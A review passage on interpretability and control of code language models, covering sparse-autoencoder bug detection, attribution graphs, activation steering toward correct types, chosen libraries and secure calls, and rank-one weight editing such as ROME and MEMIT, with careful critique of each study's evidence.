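Removing the chosen direction broke 83.6 percent of the programs that had been right. Removing a control direction, from a feature that did not distinguish right from wrong programs, broke 19.0 percent. The chosen direction clearly matters for writing programs, but this doesn't show that it represents correctness. Without it, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, which also fails every test. The tokens it promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment signs, so it may help the model to start writing formatted code.

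Tahimic and Cheng likewise removed a direction associated with wrong programs to try to reduce errors. This fixed 2.2 percent of the wrong programs, while removing the control direction fixed 5.5 percent. That arbitrary change to the weights fixed a larger share than the chosen steering direction had. Steering and changing the weights are different interventions, but the result suggests that any disturbance to the model may fix some programs, much as a second sample sometimes succeeds by chance.

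To see what steering changed, they measured how attention from the last prompt token was distributed. Steering towards correct programs raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect ones lowered it by 12.7. They recommend prompts that emphasize test examples over long descriptions. This is plausible, but they did not try such prompts, and the steering towards incorrect programs was so strong that the model repeated the digit 8 instead of writing a program.

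### Detecting bugs in existing Java code

An alarm might work better on a finished program. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used functions that each came in a buggy and a corrected version. They ran both versions through GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B, applied an SAE, and kept the features whose strength differed most between the two versions on average. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classified single functions as buggy or not. The best results were:

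| Source of the bugs | Number of bugs | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent commits to open-source projects | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J, from 17 open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, with bugs inserted on purpose | 162 | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each set are buggy, so labeling every function buggy gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The best classifier's F1 on the HumanEval bugs was no higher than that. The other two results are higher, and they also beat three language models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. But the highest score comes from the smallest set, where the fifth reserved for testing was only about 36 functions. The researchers also tried features from every layer, and with so few test cases the best of many attempts can score well by luck.

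One of their examples shows why such a feature is hard to interpret. A Java function builds a database address and adds a trailing slash even if no database name follows. An SAE feature was especially strong where the code joins pieces of the address. This is near the bug, but the corrected version also joins pieces of the address, so the feature may mark a kind of operation that often goes wrong rather than the mistake itself.

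Melo and colleagues also warn more generally that their features might reflect superficial patterns in the tokens instead of anything the model learned about bugs. Earlier research had found that SAEs trained on models with random weights can produce features that seem about as interpretable as those from trained models.

### Attribution graphs

A single feature gives no account of how the model arrived at a token. An *attribution graph* tries to give one by connecting the features that were active on a particular prompt. The token attribution graphs mentioned earlier connect words in the text, while these connect features inside the model. Researchers build one as follows:

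1. They train a *transcoder* for each layer. Like an SAE, it uses a few active features out of many, but it predicts the output of the layer's feed-forward part from the input to that part.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active. For each layer and position, they also record the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real output. This difference becomes an *error node*, which stands for computation the features don't explain.
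3. They hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed at their values from this run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. For each pair of nodes, they calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one. If a feature has a strength of 3 and each unit of it raises the input of a later feature by 0.2, the connection has a weight of 0.6.
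5. They trace the contributions back from the predicted tokens and discard nodes and connections with little influence.

For the line `U, S, V = torch.`, such a graph might contain a path from the token `V`, through a feature for the three factors of a decomposition, to the token `svd`. The path would show that information from `V` reached the prediction, but not why an attention head attended to `V`, because step 3 takes the attention patterns as given.

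### CodeCircuit

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *CodeCircuit* whether the shape of an attribution graph reveals an error. They had Gemma-2-2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model that Tahimic and Cheng studied, solve MBPP problems in Python and translated versions in Java and C++. They built a graph for each line of code and measured properties such as the number of active features, the total influence of the error nodes, the density of connections, and how much of the influence passes through a few central nodes. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these measurements, along with the probability of the model's most likely next token, to predict whether the line was right.

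The table gives the AUROC for recognizing wrong lines. The baselines measure the model's confidence and how its activations change from layer to layer.

| Language | Best baseline | CodeCircuit, trained on this language | CodeCircuit, trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.532–0.554 |
| Java | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.587–0.622 |
| C++ | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.571–0.593 |

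CodeCircuit clearly beat the baselines when tested on the language it was trained on. None of the baselines was a probe, which is a plain classifier on the activations, trained on the same labelled lines. The comparison shows that the graphs contain more information than the model's confidence does, but it doesn't show whether they are better than a probe, which takes far less computation.

The results across languages are weak. A classifier trained on Java reached only 0.554 on Python, and one trained on Python did worse on C++ than the best baseline. He and colleagues still interpret the results as evidence that all three languages share some signs of error, since every score was above that of the highest token probability.

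Even the Python classifier would often interrupt a reviewer if it were used to warn about errors. To catch 95 percent of the wrong lines, it had to flag 78 percent of the right ones. At the Python data's error rate of 18.4 percent, 1,000 lines would produce about 810 warnings, 635 of them false. A reviewer who accepted more missed errors could get fewer false warnings.

The labels are a more serious problem. He and colleagues had GPT-4o label each line as right or wrong instead of running the programs to determine which lines were wrong, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's labels. They also instructed GPT-4o to mark every line after the first departure from the task as wrong. If a program failed to transpose Vᴴ in its third line and then correctly returned the first column of the result, the return statement would also be marked wrong.

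This rule makes later lines more likely to be labelled wrong. Later lines also follow more text, which tends to activate more features and produce a larger graph. The number of active features was one of the measurements that differed between right and wrong lines, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognize a line's position in the program. He and colleagues report no adjustment for this confounder. CodeCircuit's AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 on longer programs, which He and colleagues attribute to richer activations. The rise could also mean that position predicts the label better when a program has more lines. Labelling only the first faulty line and comparing lines at the same position would help settle this.

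He and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help to correct errors, using a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, so the range could stop shrinking and leave the program running forever. Using the graph, the researchers found a feature in the middle layers that they interpreted as a preference for greedy matching. When they set this feature to zero and generated the code again, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed a correct program.

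He and colleagues also mention successful corrections from strengthening other features, but give no success rate and no comparison with randomly chosen features. One repaired program can't show how often the method works or how many correct programs it would break. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, steering repaired individual programs convincingly but made the model worse overall. Building the graphs is also slow, and He and colleagues skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, which would exclude most real source files.

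### Whether sparse autoencoders are worth the effort

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders. It argues that predicting an outcome, controlling it and explaining it each need different evidence. A feature can predict bugs even if the model doesn't use it to write code. Altering a feature can also change the output when that feature didn't cause the original output.

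The survey describes an experiment in which this last problem occurred. The researchers copied activity along a chosen direction from one run of a model into another, and the answer changed as they expected. But one part of the direction varied with the concept without affecting the output, while the other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. Copying the activity connected the two parts and changed the answer by a route the model did not normally use. The same may have happened with the corrected binary search, since He and colleagues did not test whether the suppressed feature was part of the model's usual route to `high = mid`.

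An intervention can also do damage that has nothing to do with the chosen feature. If researchers replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, they lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

new activation = x + (new strength − old strength) × d

This preserves the unexplained remainder, as Tahimic and Cheng's steering method does, but it doesn't guarantee that the new activation resembles any the model would produce on its own.

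Simpler methods often do as well as SAEs or better. For classification, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the apparent advantage of SAE features shrank when researchers gave ordinary probes the same kind of information. For control, they cite a test of making a model answer in a chosen human language, in which a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 and the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, so the question remains open.

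Features with clear meanings are not necessarily effective for making corrections. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could describe the features and predict when they would be active, and the steering score measured how well the features steered the model's text. The rank correlation between the scores was about 0.30, which means that in roughly 65 percent of pairs, the SAE with the more interpretable features was also better at steering. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved considerably, but the correlation fell to about zero. The tests used general instructions, not programming tasks.

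Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the developer already knows which error to look for. A developer worried about transposed axes could generate many versions of functions like `svd_basis`, test the direction of the main axis in each, and train a probe on the results. A text search is enough to find `torch.svd()`. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what distinguishes the failures, because its features can suggest explanations that no one thought to label. The developer would then have to test each explanation on new programs and compare the results with those of an alarm that always fires.

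## Steering generation towards types, libraries and secure calls

Steering a model is easier when the target is a property that can be named and shown in pairs of examples, such as a type annotation, a library or a secure call. Correctness is a harder target because it means something different in every program. When Tahimic and Cheng steered a model towards correct programs in general, they broke more programs than they fixed, although *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports a correctness direction that works in two code models.

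### The difference-in-means recipe

The usual steering direction comes from the same subtraction of averages that worked well for correctness probes. To steer a model from `torch.svd()` to `torch.linalg.svd()`, a developer would:

1. collect pairs of programs that differ in the call and in as little else as possible;
2. run the model on them and record the activations at one layer;
3. average the activations for the new call, average those for the old call, and subtract the second average from the first;
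4. steer with the resulting direction v at a strength α, adding α × v to the activations at that layer during generation.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and there are two pairs:

| | New call | Old call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Average | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (2, 0) |

The second number varies for reasons unrelated to the call, and this variation cancels out. Suppose the model writes the new call whenever the first number is above 1. On `svd_basis` the activation is (0.5, 3), so the model writes the old call. Adding 0.5 × (2, 0) gives (1.5, 3), so the model writes the new call. With α = 5 the activation would be (10.5, 3), far outside the range of the examples. The later layers never processed such a vector in training, so their output may be nonsense.

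The cancellation fails if the pairs also differ in some other consistent way. For example, if every program with the new call were longer, and the second number grew with length, steering would also push the model towards longer programs.

### Restoring correct types

Python and TypeScript let programmers leave out type annotations, and code models are good at filling them in. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, looked for cases where the models fail. They took programs for which a model predicted an annotation correctly, then renamed variables and types or removed other annotations, one random edit at a time, until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one example, a model correctly predicted `dict` for an argument named `config`. After they renamed it `__tmp0`, the model predicted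 `Repository`, a type it had made up.

The researchers paired each original program with its edited version, recorded the activations at the last token before the annotation, averaged over hundreds of pairs, and added the resulting directions to five adjacent layers. They tested each of five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 100 other failures. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, steering corrected 50 to 60 percent of the wrong types. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80 percent.

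A random vector did much worse, so the steering vector did more than give the model a second try. Putting two solved examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering. Directions computed from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as those computed from Python, and vice versa.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that unusual names fail to activate it. The transfer between languages supports this. However, most of the models were probably trained on the original programs, so steering might partly help a model reproduce an annotation from its training data. Testing on programs written after the models were trained would show whether it does. The test sets also contain only failures, so the experiment doesn't measure how many correct predictions steering would break.

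Steering was less useful when the model's answer was vague rather than wrong, such as `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. Across all combinations of model, language and edit, steering changed fewer answers to the expected type when more of the original answers had passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69).

### Choosing a language or library

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) applied the recipe to five choices: PyTorch or TensorFlow; Python or C++; Matplotlib or Seaborn for charts; NumPy or CuPy, its counterpart for graphics cards; and C++'s standard template library (STL) or the Boost libraries. For each choice between libraries, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that asked for one option, 100 that asked for the other and 100 that mentioned neither. For Python and C++, the researchers adapted 162 existing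 programming problems. They used half of the prompts to select a layer and the rest for testing.

When prompts mentioned neither option, the models usually used Python and NumPy and rarely C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering shifted these preferences in all three models. It almost completely determined CodeGemma-7B's choice. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also responded strongly, but more when steered towards common options than rare ones. Llama-3.1-8B responded less.

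The researchers then steered against the prompt, for instance towards PyTorch when the prompt asked for TensorFlow, and steering often overrode the prompt. It was most effective for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, the STL and NumPy, and less reliable for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Overriding the prompt is a disadvantage for a team that only wants to change the default, because a direction that is always active could go against a user's explicit request.

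Another language model, Qwen3-32B, identified which library each program used but did not check whether the program worked. A program that called nonexistent CuPy functions would therefore count as a success. The choice between `torch.svd()` and `torch.linalg.svd()` is also narrower than any of these five choices, since both functions belong to the same library.

### Secure code that still works

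Many security problems depend on a choice of this narrower kind, such as which hash function to call. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from 50 pairs of insecure and corrected Python snippets. They showed the model both snippets as options A and B, appended one letter as the answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. The secure snippet was A about half the time, so the letter itself made no difference on average. This method captures the contrast between secure and insecure code in one token, so there is no need to choose which token of a long program to record.

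They also compared this direction with the activations for individual tokens. In a function that hashed passwords with the insecure MD5, the activations for some tokens pointed strongly in the opposite direction. They conclude that models often represent a flaw internally while writing it. As with probes, the model may not use this information to choose the call, so steering is the more important test.

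The benchmark CodeGuard+ has 91 prompts covering 34 kinds of weakness in Python, C and C++. Unit tests check whether the programs work, and two code analysers look for vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentages before and after steering.

| Model | Passes the unit tests | Passes and has no detected vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
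| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

Steering didn't generally make programs less functional. Among the code-specialized models Wendlinger and colleagues tested, only CodeLlama clearly lost correctness while gaining security, although they write that such models typically do. DeepSeek-Coder improved on both measures, and the change for StarCoder2 was within the margin of error.

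The gains are modest in absolute terms. On CWEval, a harder benchmark covering five languages, steering raised the share of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that were both functional and secure from 16.8 to 20.1 percent. On CodeGuard+, constrained decoding did better than steering for the two models tested with both, and combining the two methods did best. For Llama 3.1, the share of functional and secure programs was 52.9 percent with steering, 59.2 percent with constraints and 61.6 percent with both.

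Evaluations should test security and function on the same program. When the researchers put a comment emphasizing security at the start of StarCoder2's prompts instead of steering the model, 81.7 percent of its distinct programs that compiled counted as secure, but only 19.6 percent of its outputs passed the unit tests. The model had often written only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

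### Different vulnerabilities respond differently

An average over 34 weaknesses can hide large differences between them. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) computed separate directions for five kinds of vulnerability in Python. They sampled programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled them with the code analyser CodeQL, and paired safe and vulnerable programs written for the same prompt.

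Steering towards safety alone often made programs less correct. The DuoSteer method therefore adds a second direction, computed from pairs of safe programs in which only one program is correct. It applies each direction to its own set of attention heads. The table gives the percentages without steering and with DuoSteer. GPT-4.1 judged correctness.

| Vulnerability | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs |
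|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 0.0 | 58.8 → 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 3.9 | 90.2 → 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 37.2 | 25.5 → 27.5 |
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 30.0 | 72.9 → 61.4 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 → 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 |

Steering worked best for unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds objects from data that may contain malicious code. For path traversal, which lets users reach files outside the intended folder, steering removed few vulnerabilities and correctness fell by 11.5 points. For cross-site scripting, where a user's text can run as code in a web page, the number of vulnerable programs dropped sharply, but correctness also dropped sharply, and unit tests confirmed the drop in correctness.

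Each figure comes from only 51 test questions, or 70 for path traversal. The apparent worsening for certificates is a change from three vulnerable programs to four. The combined gain in safety and correctness was statistically significant for three of the five vulnerabilities, and the loss on path traversal was not significant. Yan and Yao also chose the settings using the test questions, which favours steering. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still improved the combined score for four of the five vulnerabilities. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, DuoSteer improved the combined score for all five, including path traversal.

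They suggest that these differences depend on how consistent the fixes were across the pairs. For unsafe deserialization, the safe programs nearly always replaced one dangerous call in a similar way, and the safety direction alone reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 45.1 points. The replacements for code injection were more varied, and the share fell by 17.7 points. For path traversal, 55 percent of the pairs had no clear type of fix, and the share fell by 5.8 points. Five vulnerabilities are too few to confirm the pattern, but it fits the recipe, because inconsistent differences cancel out when they are averaged. Replacing `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()` resembles the deserialization case.

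Listing the pitfalls in the prompt usually worked less well than steering. It lowered the share of vulnerable deserialization programs to 11.8 percent, but only 15.7 percent of the programs were then correct. On path traversal, it prevented more vulnerabilities than steering did, but again greatly reduced correctness.

### One direction for many repairs

A provider would prefer not to maintain a separate direction for every mistake. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction could work for ten mistakes in the use of cryptography. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The programs in each pair differed in one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1, or whether to run 100,000 iterations of key derivation or only 100.

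Subtracting the activations of the insecure program from those of the secure one gives a *repair vector*. The researchers compared repair vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the same mistake in different languages, the average similarity was 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model. For different mistakes in the same language, it was 0.10 to 0.13. The vectors thus depend much more on the mistake than on the language.

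A plain average of repair vectors would mostly reflect a few mistakes, because the longest vectors were 14 to 23 times the length of the shortest. For example, the average of the repairs (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which almost ignores the second. Scaling each vector to length 1 first gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to both. CrypSteer scales the vectors this way, then looks for an axis that fits many of them and agrees with as many kinds of repair as possible. Averaging the scaled vectors did almost as well, with a share of secure and valid programs within about one percentage point of CrypSteer's in every model.

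Steering each of five models with a single direction raised its share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points, measured on 6,000 generated programs per model. The gain was still 3.9 to 13.2 points when the researchers computed the direction without data on the mistake being tested, so the shared direction captures more than ten separate replacements. In every model, it also produced more programs that were secure and valid than directions computed separately for each mistake and language.

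All ten mistakes concern cryptography, so the experiment doesn't show that the same direction would prevent path traversal. Wendlinger and colleagues used one direction for a wider range of weaknesses, but with smaller gains. Lu and colleagues compared CrypSteer with that method, using the same prompts and strength, and found that CrypSteer produced more secure cryptographic code in all five models. But they hadn't tuned the layer or strength for Wendlinger and colleagues' method.

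Some of the newly secure programs were unusable. The share that was both secure and structurally valid rose by only 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points, and in four of the five models the share of valid programs fell by 1.7 to 3.2 points. A program counts as valid if it parses or compiles and makes the required calls with suitable arguments, which is a weaker requirement than passing tests. Anyone who can steer a model can also reverse the direction, and doing so lowered the share of Llama's programs that were secure from 62.1 to 33.2 percent.

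### Steering a whole layer or selected heads

The simplest option is to add one direction to the residual stream at a single layer. The developer can choose the layer as Rahman and colleagues did, by trying each one on held-out prompts and counting how often the model writes the target library. In Wendlinger and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, steering changed the most answers at layers 13 to 15 of 32. For types, steering worked best in the later middle layers, and steering five adjacent layers worked better than steering one.

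Steering individual attention heads is more selective. In Llama 3.1, a head's output has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. Yan and Yao compared two ways to choose the heads. One trains a probe on each head's output and takes the heads whose probes best distinguish safe from vulnerable programs. The other sets a head's output to zero and measures

effect = preference for the safe program without the head − preference with the head

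The model's preference for safe code is the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the safe program minus the average for the vulnerable program. If removing an attention head lowers this preference from 0.30 to 0.22, the effect is −0.08, and the head normally favours safe code.

The two rankings were almost unrelated. Hase and colleagues similarly found that where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. However, the researchers measured effects only for the 256 heads with the best probes, so they could have missed important heads among the other 768.

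The next table shows their results averaged over the five vulnerabilities. For the last column, the share of correct programs is multiplied by the share without a detected vulnerability, and the products are then averaged. Each product only approximates the share of programs that are correct and have no detected vulnerability, because the two properties may be correlated.

| What was steered | Vulnerable | Correct | Combined score |
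|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 57.7% | 32.3 |
| A whole layer | 28.9% | 59.5% | 43.6 |
| Heads chosen by probe | 33.1% | 63.7% | 42.2 |
| Heads chosen by effect | 21.1% | 51.6% | 42.2 |
| Heads chosen by effect, with a correctness direction | 15.8% | 65.2% | 57.9 |

Among the methods that steer with a single direction, choosing heads by their effect prevented the most vulnerabilities, but it also broke more programs, so its combined score was no better than that of steering a whole layer. Adding the correctness direction produced the large improvement. Steering heads takes more data and many more test runs, so a developer could reasonably start with a whole layer and turn to heads only if steering damages the programs.

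### How strongly to steer, and when

Steering must be strong enough to change the model's choice but not so strong that it degrades the output. Rahman and colleagues steered CodeGemma's choice between Matplotlib and Seaborn at strengths from 1 to 4.5. As the strength rose, the model used the intended library more often, but beyond a moderate strength its programs became repetitive or incomplete. These values don't carry over to other studies, because the length of a steering direction depends on the model and the examples used to compute it.

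Lu and colleagues made steering strengths easier to compare by measuring them in units of σ, the typical spread of a model's activations around their average. A strength of 1σ worked reasonably well in all five models, but 2σ lowered the share of secure and valid programs in four of them. Counting working programs that contain the wanted call is therefore a safer way to choose the strength than counting all programs that contain it.

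A developer also has to decide whether steering should always be active. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained a probe for each of nine vulnerabilities and added the matching direction only when its probe indicated a risk. They also reduced the strength exponentially with each new token, because repeated additions built up and made long outputs less meaningful. Their tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show the effect of each choice:

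| Steering | Secure programs | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Always active, fading | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Only when a probe fires, constant strength | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Only when a probe fires, fading | 84.3% | 82.0% |

Using the probes improved both measures compared with steering all the time. Fading the steering strength reduced security slightly but prevented most of the damage to ordinary programs. The 2.1-point gain over the unsteered model on HumanEval is about three problems, so it may be due to chance. The security figures come from different prompts, so it is unclear whether the secure programs also worked. Fading also leaves little correction for an insecure call late in a long file.

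On this model, the probes classified an average of 79 percent of programs correctly in a test with equal numbers of secure and vulnerable programs. If each of nine probes wrongly flagged 21 percent of secure code, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 88 percent of secure code (1 − 0.79⁹). Real errors probably overlap, which would lower this figure, but a detector for many vulnerabilities can still trigger steering most of the time. Running every probe at every token also slows generation, whereas adding a vector takes almost no time.

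A developer who changes models should recompute the directions. Yu and colleagues moved directions from Qwen2.5-Coder to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size. The share of secure programs rose from 75.3 to 78.0 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 63.6 to 58.2 percent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

### What steering can repair

These results mostly fit the view that steering can change a model's choice between alternatives it has already learned but can't add information it lacks. The direction is a fixed vector, and the model's weights have to turn the altered activation into code. Steering towards `linalg` might make the model begin the new call, but the weights still have to produce `full_matrices=False` and the line that transposes Vᴴ.

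The successes with types fit this view, because every test program was derived from a program whose type the model had originally predicted correctly. The result for unsafe deserialization also fits, because Yan and Yao sampled both the safe and the vulnerable programs from the model they steered. The weaker results for Boost and CuPy fit too, though the libraries' rarity may also make it harder to compute a good direction.

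But steering can fail even when a model can produce both alternatives. Llama had written both safe and vulnerable programs for the path traversal prompts, yet steering hardly reduced the vulnerabilities. The type models had likewise predicted `Config` on the original program and `dict` on the edited one, and steering often failed to bring `Config` back. The alternatives also have to differ consistently enough for an average to capture the difference.

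The other half of the claim, that steering can't add missing knowledge, has less direct support. None of these experiments steered a model towards a function released after the model was trained. A suitable test would compute a direction from programs that use such a function, then check whether the steered model writes working calls to it in new programs. If the model produced only the function's name with invented arguments, the claim would hold.

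Steering looks promising for `torch.svd()`. Wang and colleagues found that models write both the old and the new call, and the replacement is the same in most programs. The pairs should include the argument and the transposition so that the direction represents more than the function's name. A developer could use a text search instead of a probe to decide when to steer. If the search finds `torch.svd(` in a finished line, the model can regenerate that line with steering. Outputs without the old call would not change. The developer would still have to check how the program uses V and keep the direction in place for later sessions.

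## Changing the weights to correct an output

A change to the weights becomes part of the model, so the corrected call should appear in every later session without the need to add a steering direction during generation. The change also has to leave the model's other behavior intact. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to change and by how much.

Before language models, software engineers repaired small neural networks, mostly image classifiers, much as they repair programs. They found the neurons that caused a wrong answer, changed them and tested the network again. Gu and colleagues, who later applied the idea to code models, describe methods that find the faulty neurons by causal analysis and then adjust them. Another method, VERE, uses formal verification to guide the repair, and its developers tested it on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a network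 misbehave). Verification takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, a code model writes a long series of tokens that depend on each other.

### The simplest edit

The feed-forward part of a layer expands its input into the activations of many neurons. A matrix W converts these activations into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a store. The list of neuron activations is a *key* k, and the output Wk is the *value* the store returns. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

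Suppose that on `svd_basis(points)` the value Wk leads the model to write `svd`, and that a different value v* would lead it to write `linalg`. The smallest change to W that replaces one value with the other is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The correction, v* − Wk, is a column and the key, kᵀ, is a row, so their product is a matrix the size of W. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, because the two factors kᵀk cancel. The change is *rank-one* because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, kᵀ.

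The edit also affects other prompts. For a prompt with key q, the new value is

W′q = Wq + (v* − Wk) × (kᵀq / kᵀk)

If both keys have length 1, kᵀk is 1 and kᵀq is the cosine of the angle between them. A prompt whose key has a cosine of 0.9 with k receives 90 percent of the correction. If the correction is (−2, 2), the value for q changes by (−1.8, 1.8). A prompt with a perpendicular key receives no correction, and one with a cosine of −0.5 receives half the correction with the opposite sign.

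That 90 percent is desirable if q comes from `svd_basis(data_points)`, but not if it comes from a function in which `torch.` should be followed by `stack`. The formula contains only the keys, so both prompts receive the same share of the correction. The output changes if that share is large enough for the new token to overtake the old one. If 60 percent is enough, and the later layers respond in proportion, every prompt with a cosine above 0.6 will switch to `linalg`.

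### ROME and MEMIT

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, adds information about which keys are common. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate a matrix C by averaging kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text, and use it to change the direction of the edit:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C is the identity matrix, this is the simple edit again. Otherwise, it gives k its new value while changing the values of ordinary keys as little as possible. For example, suppose there are two neurons, the edited key is (1, 1), and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary keys vary mostly along the first coordinate. A prompt with the key (1, 0) would receive 50 percent of a simple edit but only 20 percent of ROME's. For a prompt with the rarer key (0, 1), the share rises from 50 percent to 80 percent. For a code model, it would make sense to estimate C from code, since Wikipedia may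 contain few of the keys whose values the edit should preserve.

To edit a fact such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist), ROME

1. runs the model on the subject, "Pierre Curie", after 50 short random prefixes, and averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token to get k;
2. searches by gradient descent for a value v* that makes the model answer "medicine", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Pierre Curie is a";
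3. inserts the pair with the formula above.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the new answer became more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gives the percentage on which the old answer remained more probable.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
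|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After the edit to Pierre Curie, an older method called MEND also made the model say the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine, and ROME did not. But ROME makes one edit at a time, and each edit works in only one direction, so changing the answers to both "The Space Needle is" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes two edits. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them.

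MEMIT is their method for many edits at once, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It no longer requires each new key to return exactly its new value. Instead it looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on the old keys and the new ones together. The solution is to add

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is a new key, and the matching column of R is its correction. C₀ represents the old keys. Nobody has a list of what a model stored during training, so the researchers again average kkᵀ over ordinary text, then multiply the result by a number λ, typically 15,000, to get C₀. A higher λ preserves more of the old knowledge but weakens the new. For example, if there is one new key of length 1 and C₀ is 0.25 times the identity, the key receives 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of its correction.

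MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The lowest layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until the last supplies the rest. MEMIT has to recalculate the keys after each layer, because an edit alters the input of every layer above it.

After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J answered 96.7 percent of the edited questions correctly and 89.7 percent of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent before the edits. When the same edits were made one after another with ROME, the model scored 21.0 percent on the edited questions and 0.9 percent on unrelated ones. MEMIT remains a standard point of comparison. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent all methods that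 first locate a fact and then edit it.

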